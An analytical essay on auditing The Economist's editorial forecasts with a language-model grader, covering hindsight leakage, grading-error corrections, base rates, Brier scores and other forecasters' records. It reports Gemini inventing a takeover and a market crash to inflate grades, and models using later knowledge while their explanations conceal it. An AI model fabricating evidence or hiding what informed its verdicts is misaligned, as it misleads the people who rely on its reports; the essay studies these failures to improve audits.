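The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, probably because elections and wars get far more coverage, which makes their outcomes harder to suppress. Elections and wars are also among the main subjects of The Economist's leaders.

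A model's explanation sometimes reveals the leak. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' votes to ratify, which took place after the date it was supposed to be reasoning from. Usually the leak is harder to see. Nearly 99% of the explanations written by models trained to reason at length didn't mention later events, yet these models had a gap almost 50% larger than the others'. An auditor therefore can't rule out leakage by reading a model's explanation.

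The wording and position of the instruction affect how much a model leaks. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models leaked less when told to use only information from before a date than when told to assume that it was that date, and less when the instruction came before the question than after it. A person would take all these versions to mean the same thing. More capable models were not reliably better, perhaps because they have memorised more. Extra training in spotting such leaks cut leakage in two small models by about 40 percentage points.

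In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) of the Bank of Russia devised a test that doesn't require knowing what a model has memorised. They gave a model a few economic statistics from, say, May 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked it to forecast America's interest rate a year ahead. Then they repeated the request with the same statistics and instruction, but changed the supposed date of the forecast to well after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction would make much the same forecasts both times. None of the models they tested passed.

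These experiments probably overstate the problem for grading. A forecaster has to produce a number from scratch, whereas a grader works from the editorial's own words, and when those are as clear as "ending 2026 at about $88" there isn't much room for hindsight. Vaguer sentences are riskier, and the best protection is to leave the model less to decide. An auditor could set the default deadline and the treatment of words such as "may" before grading starts. A more thorough solution would be to extract the forecasts with a model trained only on text from before the editorial appeared. Researchers have built such models, but Eliseev and Seleznev point out that they are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones, and correspondingly worse.

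### Two informal trials

Seven months before The Economist's article, Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, used GPT-5.1 Thinking to grade old comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. As Karpathy (2025) describes in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, he took the 30 front-page articles from each day of December 2015, 930 in all, along with their comment threads. The model summarised each thread, described what happened afterwards, picked the most prescient and most mistaken comments, and graded the commenters from A+ to F. This took about an hour and cost about $58. The model had a tool for browsing the web, according to Karpathy's *HN Time Capsule* (2025), where he published the results.

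Karpathy thought the model's analysis of the first thread was better and more detailed than his own. He may well be right, but he did not report checking a sample of the grades. He also asked the model, in a single request, to choose which comments counted as predictions, decide what they meant and grade them, and it knew the outcome throughout. A commenter who made one lucky guess and one who explained the technology well could both get an A. This hardly matters for finding interesting old comments, but the method would not be a sound way to produce a hit rate.

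The cost is the most useful part of the result for a newspaper. At about six cents a text, grading 7,000 leaders would cost roughly $440. GPT-5.5 is more expensive than GPT-5.1, but even at five times that price the grading would cost about $2,200. An auditor can afford to repeat it several times with different models and different rules.

Language models can give very different grades to the same forecast. In December 2025 the blogger dantaylorwatt asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to mark 16 predictions about AI out of ten for *AI predictions 2025 report card*. All three gave the same mark to only two of the predictions. For the prediction that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI startup, ChatGPT gave one, Claude gave zero and Gemini gave ten, citing Microsoft's purchase of a company called Synapse AI for $9.5bn.

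The purchase never happened. When the blogger challenged it, Gemini replied that its search results had stopped in August and that it had made up events for the rest of the year. It had also invented a crash in AI valuations and used it to justify a nine for another prediction. In both cases the invented event made the forecast look better. This was one model on one occasion, but such a mistake would be hard to find among thousands of verdicts.

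ChatGPT gave the 16 predictions an overall mark of 6, Claude gave them 6.8 and Gemini gave them 8. If a mark of seven or more counts as a hit, the hit rate is 63%, 69% or 88%, depending on the grader. Claude's overall mark was higher than the 6.4 average of its individual marks. An overall mark doesn't have to be an average, but a newspaper that wants a hit rate should count the verdicts itself rather than ask the model for a summary.

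### What grading errors do to a hit rate

Even in a sample of thousands, the grader's mistakes cancel out only if it wrongly accepts as many forecasts as it wrongly rejects.

The reported hit rate depends on the true hit rate, the share of correct forecasts that the grader marks as correct, and the share of failed forecasts that it marks as failed.

reported rate = (share accepted × true rate) + (1 − share rejected) × (1 − true rate)

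A grader's errors can produce the same reported hit rate from different true ones. Suppose a lenient grader accepts 95% of correct forecasts and 20% of failed ones. If 40 out of 100 forecasts came true, it accepts 38 of those and 12 of the 60 that failed, and reports a hit rate of 50%. A strict grader that accepts 80% of correct forecasts and 5% of failed ones would also report 50% if 60 out of 100 came true, because it would accept 48 of those and two of the 40 that failed.

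| Grader | Correct forecasts accepted | Failed forecasts rejected | True hit rate if the report is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Strict | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Even-handed | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | could be anything |

The last row shows that a grader with no ability would also report 50%, which makes it an awkward result for an audit. The Economist also found that bold forecasts did worse than the rest, which is some reassurance because random verdicts would not have produced that difference. The 50% also rules out a grader as lenient as those in *Beyond Consensus*. A model that accepts at least 75% of failed forecasts would report a hit rate of at least 75% even for a newspaper that was always wrong.

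Grading errors can also shrink the measured difference between groups of forecasts. Suppose that 70% of cautious forecasts and 30% of bold ones came true, and that the grader correctly marks 85% of the forecasts that came true and 85% of those that didn't. It will mark 64% of the cautious forecasts and 36% of the bold ones as true, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 28. If the grader was equally accurate on both groups, the real difference between The Economist's bold and cautious forecasts was larger than the measured one.

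But that condition may not hold. Bold forecasts often say that something unusual will happen, and cautious ones that things will go on much as before. A model that takes missing evidence to mean that nothing happened will therefore be too strict with the bold forecasts and too lenient with the cautious ones. If half of each group came true, the lenient and strict error rates in the table would lead the grader to report that 57.5% of the cautious forecasts and 42.5% of the bold ones came true, a 15-point gap created entirely by grading errors. I don't expect this to explain all of The Economist's finding, but it could explain part of it.

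### Checks that would help

An auditor who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that medical statisticians developed for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate + share rejected − 1) ÷ (share accepted + share rejected − 1)

To find the two shares, people have to grade a random sample of the same forecasts, preferably without seeing the model's verdicts. In one of the researchers' examples, about 200 forecasts would narrow the true rate to a range of ten percentage points. With a reported rate of 50% and a grader that is 85% accurate both ways, their method gives a margin of about seven points either side with 200 forecasts and about five with 400. The expert in the FutureSearch study took 13 minutes a question, so grading 400 at that pace would take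 one person about 87 hours. The bold forecasts need a large enough sample of their own, since the grader may make different mistakes with them.

People should also read a few dozen editorials in full and list the forecasts themselves, because checking only the model's list would not reveal the forecasts it missed. Two people should independently do at least some of the same work, because the formula treats human verdicts as the truth. If they often disagree about a type of forecast, the auditor should report that type as ungradable instead of correcting the model's score.

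A majority vote among several models can be only slightly more accurate than a single model. In Kota's study, three models were each right about 82% of the time. Their majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their mistakes had been independent, but it reached only 83% because they tended to fail on the same questions. When the models could see one another's reasoning and reconsider, the final score was only 76%. Kota blames persuasive but wrong arguments, but that can't be the main reason, because the models changed a right answer to a wrong one 45 times and a wrong answer to a right one 43 times, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

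Disagreement between models is much more useful as a warning. When Kota's three models were unanimous and confident, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 98% of the time. When they split, the majority was right only 58% of the time. A newspaper could accept the unanimous, confident verdicts and have people grade the rest, starting with the splits. People would still need to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, because the three models were unanimously wrong on more than 100 questions.

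The easiest check is to publish the verdicts. For each forecast, readers would need the original sentence, the question and deadline that the model derived from it, the verdict and the evidence. They could then grade the forecast by their own rules. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, does something like this with its old predictions. Of the 59 it had graded by July 2026, 31 were hits, eight were partly right and 20 were misses, so a reader can work out a hit rate of 53%, or 59% with half marks for those that were partly right. Readers are also good at catching invented facts. Someone who followed the industry soon spotted the takeover that Gemini had made up in its verdict.

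## What does being right half the time mean?

The Economist's hit rate of about 50% means little unless we know how likely the predicted events were in the first place. It is an excellent record if the newspaper was forecasting surprises, but a poor one if it was forecasting what usually happens.

### Base rates

A hit rate of 50% is better compared with the base rate, meaning how often similar events happen anyway, than with a coin toss. Tossing a coin to decide whether to say that an event would or wouldn't happen would make a writer right about half the time, however likely the events were. But leader writers also choose which events to forecast. Someone who picked similar events at random and predicted that each would happen would be right at the base rate, which is 50% only when such events have an even chance of happening.

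Suppose 20% of finance ministers lose their jobs each year, and two writers each make 100 forecasts about them and get 50 right. The first writer names 100 ministers who will go. Picking names at random would have got about 20 right, so this writer knows a lot about politics. The second names 100 who will stay. Picking names at random would have got about 80 right, so this writer did worse than chance.

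A skill score puts this comparison into a number. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international group of weather researchers, gives a general formula, which for hit rates becomes:

skill score = (hit rate − benchmark's hit rate) ÷ (100% − benchmark's hit rate)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who only matches the benchmark scores 0. The writer who predicted the departures scores (50 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or about 0.38. The rival scores (50 − 80) ÷ (100 − 80), or −1.5.

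Weather forecasters have argued about how to interpret success rates since 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" were right. Two months later G.K. Gilbert pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's overall success rate therefore showed no skill, but his tornado warnings showed a good deal. Tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, so 100 random warnings would have caught about two. Finley issued 100 warnings and caught 28.

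Finley's critics disagreed about how much credit he deserved. Within six months Gilbert, the logician C.S. Peirce and the mathematician M.H. Doolittle had each proposed a measure that allowed for lucky hits, and Murphy reports scores of 0.22, 0.52 and 0.14 respectively. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* gives 0.36 on another common measure. All four scores indicate some skill, but the measures weight false alarms and missed tornadoes differently.

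A low hit rate can also be acceptable for warnings. If taking shelter costs a town $1,000 and a correct warning saves it $10,000, then heeding all 100 of Finley's warnings, 28 of which were correct, would cost $100,000 and save $280,000. By contrast, JWGFVR cites a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season as accurate but of little value. A newspaper could raise its hit rate by publishing more such forecasts, but its readers would gain little.

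The Economist's hit rate also leaves out events that its writers failed to foresee. Finley missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes, which we can count because he made a forecast for every district and period. Leader writers have no such schedule, so if they never mentioned the risk of a particular war, there is no forecast to grade. Meteorologists often use "hit rate" to mean the share of events that someone forecast, which was 55% for Finley's tornadoes. They call the figure The Economist reported, the share of forecasts that came true, the "success ratio".

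The base rate for an editorial's forecast is often debatable, because the event belongs to several groups. For example, if an editorial predicts that an Italian coalition will collapse within a year, the grader could look at how often governments fall in all democracies, in Italy, or in Italy when the coalition has a small majority. If those base rates were 15%, 50% and 70%, the same correct forecast could look impressive or routine. The narrowest group is usually the most relevant but contains the fewest cases.

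### Brier scores and calibration

A hit rate takes no account of how sure the forecaster was. The usual remedy is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If a forecaster gives two events an 80% chance and only one happens, the squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.64, and the score is 0.34. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, according to the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*.

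In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. Someone who correctly thinks rain has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Claiming to be certain of rain would worsen the expected score to 0.30. A hit rate lacks this protection, since forecasters can improve it by sticking to easy subjects.

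The Brier score needs a benchmark too, because rare events make low scores easy. If tornadoes strike on 2% of occasions, a person who always gives them a 2% chance will score about 0.02 while knowing nothing about the weather. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns that people often misinterpret the score, sometimes badly. Dividing by a benchmark's score avoids this particular mistake:

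Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ benchmark's Brier score)

Brier gave an example with ten forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and giving a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42. The skill score is therefore 1 − (0.19 ÷ 0.42), or about 0.55. (His original formula counts "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles both scores but leaves the skill score unchanged.)

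Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, a grader groups forecasts with similar probabilities and works out the gap for each group:

calibration gap = average stated probability − share of the events that happened

If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance and six happen, the gap is ten percentage points. Brier also reported on a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, with much larger gaps. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Weather forecasters have since become exceptionally well calibrated, according to *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, partly because they get so much feedback.

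A hit rate of 50% would suggest that The Economist's writers were overconfident if they had been 80% sure of their forecasts, but not if they had thought of them as even bets. Even good calibration wouldn't prove that they had much insight. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which days will be wet.

### Forecasts without probabilities

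A grader can work out a hit rate from the outcomes alone, but a Brier score or a calibration test also requires probabilities. Most of the editorials don't state any, so the grader would have to supply them.

The crudest way is to assume that the writers were equally sure of every forecast. With a hit rate of 50%, this gives the following results:

| Assumed probability | Brier score | Calibration gap |
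|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | none |
| 60% | 0.26 | 10 points |
| 80% | 0.34 | 30 points |
| 100% | 0.50 | 50 points |

The differences come entirely from how the grader interprets "will". The Economist appears wildly overconfident if the word means certainty, but only slightly overconfident if it means "probably will".

A better way is to ask readers how likely the text makes each event sound. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues did this in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012) for 14 documents on international politics by American intelligence agencies and two private publishers, Stratfor and Jane's. Three to six experienced readers gave each forecast a probability based on the document, trying to ignore their own opinions. People who had not seen the documents then judged whether the events had happened, and reached a verdict on 187 of the 237.

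The inferred probabilities were fairly well calibrated, with an average gap of 11 points. But the documents did poorly on simpler measures of error, which the researchers blamed on the choice of subjects. The documents mostly covered events that their writers thought likely but not obvious. Someone who publishes only forecasts with a 75% chance will be wrong about a quarter of them even with perfect judgement, and gets no credit for the easy ones left out. Editorial writers choose subjects in much the same way, so calibration would probably be a fairer test of their work than a raw Brier score.

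Readers often disagree about what a text implies, though. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, applied the method to 99 forecasts from intelligence reports. At least two readers supplied probabilities for 83 of them, and on 22 of those their estimates were 50 percentage points or more apart. The readers' estimates also leaned slightly towards their own opinions. Calibration was much worse this time. The reports seemed to give 24 events a chance of roughly 70%, but only eight of them happened. The researchers suspected that the questions were unusually hard, but part of the error may come from readers misunderstanding the reports.

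An auditor of The Economist could have several readers, or several language models, rate how confident each forecast sounds, and leave out forecasts on which they disagreed widely. The ratings would show how confident the editorials sounded to readers, which may differ from how confident the writers were. For a newspaper, how confident the editorials sounded is arguably more important, since readers have only the text.

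### What an average can hide

As an invented example, suppose a newspaper makes 100 forecasts, 60 of them mild and 40 bold. If it is right on 65% of the mild forecasts and 27.5% of the bold ones, then 39 mild forecasts and 11 bold ones come true, or 50 in total.

If the editors then choose to make 60% of the forecasts bold, the hit rate will fall to 42.5%, even though the writers are as good as before at both kinds. It would rise if they made a smaller share of bold forecasts. The Economist's hit rate could therefore change from year to year because its writers chose different kinds of forecasts, even if their skill stayed the same.

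The group with the higher hit rate may not be the more skilled one. Suppose the base rate was 70% for the mild forecasts and 10% for the bold ones. The mild forecasts, at 65%, would have done slightly worse than random picks, while the bold ones, at 27.5%, would have done almost three times as well as random picks. An editor who looked only at the hit rates might tell the writers to drop the bold forecasts, even though only those showed any skill.

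A forecaster's score depends on the subject of the forecasts as well as their boldness. The State of AI Report scored 75% on industry but 38% on geopolitics, counting partly correct forecasts as half. JWGFVR recommends splitting results into fairly uniform groups for this reason, if each group is large enough. The State of AI Report's geopolitics score is based on four forecasts, so one different outcome would have moved it by up to 25 points.

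### Sampling error

With a large number of forecasts, luck has much less effect on the hit rate. The usual formula for the margin of error, which covers about 95% of the variation due to chance, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(hit rate × (1 − hit rate) ÷ number of forecasts)

For 7,000 independent forecasts and a hit rate of 50%, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points either way. For 700 it is 3.7 points, and for 100 it is almost ten. (The Economist's 7,000 is the number of leaders, not of forecasts.)

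If GPT-5.5 read every editorial, the journalists didn't take a sample in the ordinary sense. The margin of error still matters for judging the writers' skill, because events could have turned out differently. For example, a close election might have gone the other way, making a correct forecast wrong even though the writer's judgement was the same.

The 1.2 points is too small, however, because related forecasts tend to succeed or fail together, as dozens about the euro crisis might if they all rested on a belief that the currency would survive. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent forecasts would carry the same amount of information:

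effective number = number of forecasts ÷ (1 + (forecasts per subject − 1) × correlation)

The correlation between outcomes within a subject is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If each subject has 20 forecasts and the correlation is 0.3, both of which are guesses, the 7,000 forecasts carry as much information as about 1,045 independent ones. The margin of error then rises from 1.2 percentage points to about three. We can still be confident that the hit rate was near one half, if the grading was sound. The margin accounts only for luck, and grading errors could easily matter more.

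### Benchmarks

Base rates are the simplest benchmark, but a reader who wants to know whether The Economist's leaders were worth reading might ask for a harder one, such as the consensus of the time. Market prices are the best record of that consensus where they exist. When a leader says that oil will end the year above its futures price, the chance of being right is usually close to even, because that price is roughly in the middle of what traders expect. A 50% hit rate on such forecasts would suggest no skill, and a rate well above that would be remarkable, since readers could have made money from it. But if a leader says that oil will reach $150 when option prices imply a 10% chance, being right 20% of the time on forecasts like that would be impressive.

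Other benchmarks are easier to beat. Econbrowser's *Oil Price Futures and Forecasts* (2021) cites research in which futures prices predicted oil prices up to a year ahead better than a forecast of "no change". A newspaper whose oil forecasts beat "no change" might therefore still have been less accurate than futures prices.

Few political forecasts have a market price, though an auditor can sometimes create one. Stastny and Lehner posted their 99 questions on a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. The market's probabilities missed the outcomes by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 42 for the probabilities that readers inferred from the reports. The market had newer information, but the researchers doubted that this was the main reason for its lead, because the lead was no larger when more time had passed since a report's publication. This method works only for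 new forecasts, since a market opened today can't measure what people expected in 2003.

For growth, inflation and interest rates, old polls of economists can provide some of the missing benchmarks. If an editorial said inflation would be more stubborn than most people thought, a grader can check whether inflation turned out higher than the average forecast in a poll from that month. As with futures prices, the chance of guessing the right side of the average should be roughly even, unless the economists tended to err in one direction.

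Almost every other forecast can be compared with a forecast of "no change", such as that the government will stay in office, the bill will remain stuck or the border will stay where it is. "No change" is hard to beat over a few months but easier to beat over several years, so the editorial's forecast and the benchmark must have the same deadline. The State of AI Report rejects the coin toss as a benchmark for its own predictions because most of them concern unusual events. It adds that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative.

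An auditor could apply any of these benchmarks to the whole archive by recording the chance it gave each forecast of coming true when the leader appeared. The average of those chances is the expected hit rate if the benchmark was well calibrated and the newspaper had no additional information. The Economist's 50% would be a good result if that average was 40%, but if it was 60%, readers would have done better to trust the benchmark.

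## How do other forecasters' records compare?

Published hit rates for other forecasters range from 3% to 100%, but much of that variation comes from how hard the questions were and who graded the answers. The closest match to The Economist's leaders is a sample of American newspaper columns, where about half of the forecasts also came true.

### Political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), he began to wonder what it meant to call them experts. He collected their forecasts for almost 20 years and published the results in a 2005 book, "Expert Political Judgment".

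Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. They answered questions with three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Each expert divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they seemed, according to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*. Some accounts put the total at more than 82,000 forecasts, and others, including the Long Now Foundation's (2007), put it at 28,000. Both are probably right, since three ratings for each of roughly 27,500 questions would make about 82,000.

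The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that formal statistical models beat everyone. Collins adds in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that other people did even worse than the experts.

Tetlock's questions had three possible outcomes, so a random guess would be right a third of the time, rather than half the time as with a coin toss. An expert who picked the right outcome on half of the questions would have done much better than chance. The Economist's 50% therefore doesn't put its editorials level with Tetlock's experts. He also scored the experts on the probabilities they gave, not on how often they picked the right outcome.

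Tetlock also found that accuracy depended on how the experts thought, and that their politics, qualifications and access to secret information made little difference. He called the two kinds of thinker foxes and hedgehogs, after an ancient Greek line, quoted by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, which says that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one favourite idea to many subjects, often called events "certain" or "impossible", and were more likely to write "moreover" than "however". Foxes drew on many sources, doubted themselves and were happy to say "maybe".

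The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. The foxes did better, and sometimes narrowly beat the rule that predicted more of the same. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, even the best foxes' forecasts explained only 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. Hedgehogs were especially poor at long-term forecasts in their own fields. CXO Advisory suggests that the more they knew, the less flexible their thinking became.

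Tetlock's hedgehogs and foxes were individuals, so neither label fits The Economist easily. It resembles a hedgehog in that its founder created it to campaign for one big idea and its leaders seldom hedge. But readers can't infer much from a confident house style about how a writer reached an opinion, and a fox could debate a question with colleagues and still write a leader without hedging. An auditor could look for a link between style and accuracy by comparing the hit rates of leaders that concede points to the other side with those of leaders that don't.

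In mid-2011 Gardner and Tetlock pointed out that The Economist's own annual issue of forecasts, "The World in 2011", had contained no hint of the year's three biggest events so far: the Arab uprisings, the Japanese earthquake and tsunami, and the killing of Osama bin Laden. As far as they knew, nobody else had forecast any of the three either. They also thought that political forecasts stop improving once the forecaster knows about as much as an attentive reader of a paper like The Economist. If so, its writers probably can't forecast much better than their best-informed readers.

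### Pundits

Tetlock could write clear questions because he was asking for new forecasts. Anyone grading old opinion columns has to find the forecasts first. Donaldson, Doubleday and three fellow students at Hamilton College in New York state did this in *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011). They drew 26 people at random from America's most widely read columnists and the most frequent guests on three Sunday television shows. They looked for forecasts made between September 2007 and December 2008, reading about 20 randomly chosen columns for each columnist.

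Two students separately worked through each person's output, then agreed on a list of forecasts. They rated each forecast's wording from 1 (will not happen) to 5 (will definitely happen) and treated a 3 as a hedge. They dropped forecasts they couldn't test, and conditional ones whose condition never came about.

Six of the 26 pundits did significantly better than a coin toss, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 were not significantly different from one. Paul Krugman of the New York Times did best, with 15 correct forecasts out of 17, and Cal Thomas, a conservative columnist, did worst, with one out of 15. The students concluded that pundits as a group were no more accurate than a coin toss.

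That conclusion depends on how the students treated hedges. When they compared each person with a coin, they counted a hedged forecast as a failure, although a coin toss has no equivalent of a hedge. They classed George Will of the Washington Post as significantly worse than a coin, although he got 18 forecasts right and 14 wrong, because he hedged on another 16. On a standard one-sided test that leaves out the hedges, nine of the 26 people beat the coin and only two did worse. Hamilton College's press release, *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*, also gives nine and two, but doesn't explain why these figures differ from the paper's.

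Adding up the students' counts for each person gives a hit rate that is easier to compare with The Economist's:

| Group | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Hit rate if hedges count as misses | Hit rate without hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 newspaper columnists | 89 | 46 | 40 | 51% | 66% |
| 14 politicians, advisers and broadcasters | 140 | 84 | 37 | 54% | 63% |
| All 26 | 229 | 130 | 77 | 53% | 64% |

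The columnists are the best comparison, because they also wrote opinion pieces without expecting anyone to grade them. Their hit rate was 51% or 66%, depending on how hedges are treated, and The Economist's figure could be equally sensitive to that choice. The sample is small, though, and Will and Thomas account for more than a third of its forecasts.

Some of the successful forecasts were also easy. The students cited David Brooks's forecast, during the financial crisis, that the government would introduce more oversight of the economy, and Maureen Dowd's that America would have many troops in Iraq for a long time. Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, scored well partly because she forecast victories for her own party in a year when it won decisively. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, repeatedly forecast that his friend John McCain would win the presidency, and got only 13 of his 41 forecasts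 right.

About two-thirds of the forecasts concerned the election, so one result decided many of them. Liberals still did better when the students removed forecasts about the November vote, but the students were wary of extending that finding to other years. The Economist's audit seems to cover about 25 years, so it depends much less on a single event.

### Dustmen and finance ministers

In 1984 The Economist asked 16 people for ten-year forecasts of economic growth, exchange rates, oil prices and similar figures. The forecasters were four London dustmen (refuse collectors), four Oxford economics students, four chairmen of multinationals and four former finance ministers. When the newspaper checked the forecasts a decade later, the dustmen and the chairmen had tied for first place and the finance ministers had come last. City AM's *Prophets and loss*, an extract from a book by Dan Gardner,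 recounts the contest and describes the forecasts as awful on average.

The result is very weak evidence that dustmen understand economies better than finance ministers. Each group had only four people, so one unusually good or bad forecaster could change the ranking. Even if all the groups had been equally skilled, the ministers would have had about a one-in-four chance of coming last. All 16 people also forecast the same ten years, so a surprise such as an unexpected change in the oil price could have helped everyone whose forecasts happened to lean the same way.

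The poor overall standard is more informative, because it suggests that the chairmen's and ministers' experience helped little over ten years. But the extract doesn't give the size of the errors, and a hit rate for numerical forecasts like these would depend on how close a guess had to be to count as correct.

### Forecasters who mark their own work

Several publications now publish a list of forecasts each year and grade their own results. The State of AI Report, which had a hit rate of 53% in July 2026, has since graded its ten forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial successes and three misses. Across all 69 of its forecasts, it now has 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial success counts as half a hit.

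State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for each verdict on the report's past forecasts, so readers can see where the grading was generous. In 2021 the report forecast that small image-recognition models would match the best score on a standard test with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best candidate had about a fifth as many parameters and scored 89.53%, short of the 90.88% it needed, but the forecast was still graded a hit.

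They also forecast in 2021 that a certain type of model would surpass people in complex games, and called that a hit because two systems had made "progress in this direction". A hit from 2023 was about AI companies moving into chips, and according to a note beside it, the 2024 edition broadened the wording. If a stricter grader had marked all three as misses, the hit rate would have been 43%.

One-year deadlines, by contrast, lower the score. In 2018 the authors forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They marked the forecast wrong in 2019, although by 2022 chips were at the centre of America's export controls. With a five-year deadline, a grader of old editorials would have marked it right.

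Vox, an American news site, did much better with its forecasts for 2025. *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (Walsh, 2025) reports that 19 were correct, four were incorrect and two were undecided. Vox's writers gave each event a probability of happening. They counted a forecast as correct if they had given the event more than a 50% chance and it happened, or less than a 50% chance and it didn't.

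"Came true" is therefore a little misleading. Vox's writers gave Congress a 20% chance of passing a major tariff bill, and Donald Trump a 5% chance of dissolving the education department. Neither happened, so both forecasts counted as correct. So did four others, about events the writers had given chances of between 10% and 40%. Someone who gave all six events a 49% chance would also have been marked correct every time, without saying anything useful. The probabilities let a reader tell the difference. The Vox writers' Brier score on these six forecasts is 0.06, which is better than the 0.24 for always saying 49%.

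The Financial Times is closer to The Economist in its readership and subjects. Its writers say in *Forecasting the world in 2026* (2025) that they usually get a couple of their 20 annual forecasts wrong, and sometimes four or five. That is a hit rate of about 90% in a typical year and 75% to 80% in a worse one. Their worst result was for 2025, when they got seven wrong, a hit rate of 65%.

The Financial Times's record isn't good evidence that it forecasts better than The Economist, because the FT often predicts that things will stay as they are. For 2026, its predictions included that Japan's prime minister would keep her job all year, that France would not hold an early presidential election and that the yuan would not strengthen much, according to bb.lv's *The AI bubble will burst, humanoid robots will enter homes* (2026). Such forecasts can be useful, particularly when other people expect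 a crisis, but they usually have a high base rate.

Matthew Yglesias, an American commentator, made 50 forecasts for 2025 and said he was 80% confident in each. He reports in *What I got wrong in 2025* (Yglesias, 2026) that 34 or 35 came true, "depending on who you believe". That is 68% or 70%, so he was probably overconfident. If each forecast had an independent 80% chance of coming true, he would have got 35 or fewer right only about 6% of the time. One of his misses was a forecast that Democrats would gain state Senate seats in Virginia and New Jersey, where no regular state Senate elections were due that year.

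### Famous futurists, and the grader's influence

Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, graded much older forecasts by hand. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for claims old enough to check. Patrick Dixon had a hit rate of 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Several others made forecasts too vague or too distant to score.

Kurzweil, an inventor known for his optimism about technology, claims a hit rate of 86%. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, supported that figure with a count of 115 correct and 12 "essentially correct" forecasts out of 147, and cited a list on Wikipedia. Luu graded the list as it stood at the time and got 7%. The gap of 79 percentage points is too large to be luck, so the two graders must have disagreed about what the forecasts meant or what counted as success. Other comparisons of hit rates from different graders may reflect the same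 kind of disagreement.

Luu's figures are also an imperfect benchmark. After the futurists did badly, he looked for better forecasters to compare them with and chose them from memory, which he admits could introduce biases. One was Steve Yegge, an engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, whose hit rate was 50%. Luu considered this decent and thought Yegge's general picture of the future was quite accurate. Another was Bryan Caplan, who had complained about The Economist's "elastic punditry". He scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative forecasts and betting against people whose forecasts he thought were bad.

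### The records side by side

| Forecasters | Number of forecasts | Choice of forecasts | Grader | Probabilities? | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist's leader writers | Unclear (about 7,000 leaders) | Found in old leaders | GPT-5.5 | Mostly no | About 50% | The Economist |
| 284 political experts | About 28,000 | Tetlock set the questions | Tetlock | Yes | Slightly better than random guessing | Gardner and Tetlock |
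| 26 American pundits and politicians | 436 | Found in old columns and broadcasts | Students | Students rated the wording | 53%, or 64% without hedges | Donaldson and colleagues |
| 16 people in the 1984 contest | Unclear | The Economist set the questions | The Economist | None reported | Dustmen and chairmen first, ministers last | City AM |
| State of AI Report | 69 | Written for grading | Its authors | No | 48%, or 57% with half marks | State of AI Report |
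| Vox, for 2025 | 25 | Written for grading | Its writers | Yes | 19 right, 4 wrong, 2 undecided | Walsh |
| Financial Times, for 2025 | 20 | Annual list | Its writers | None reported | 65% | Financial Times |
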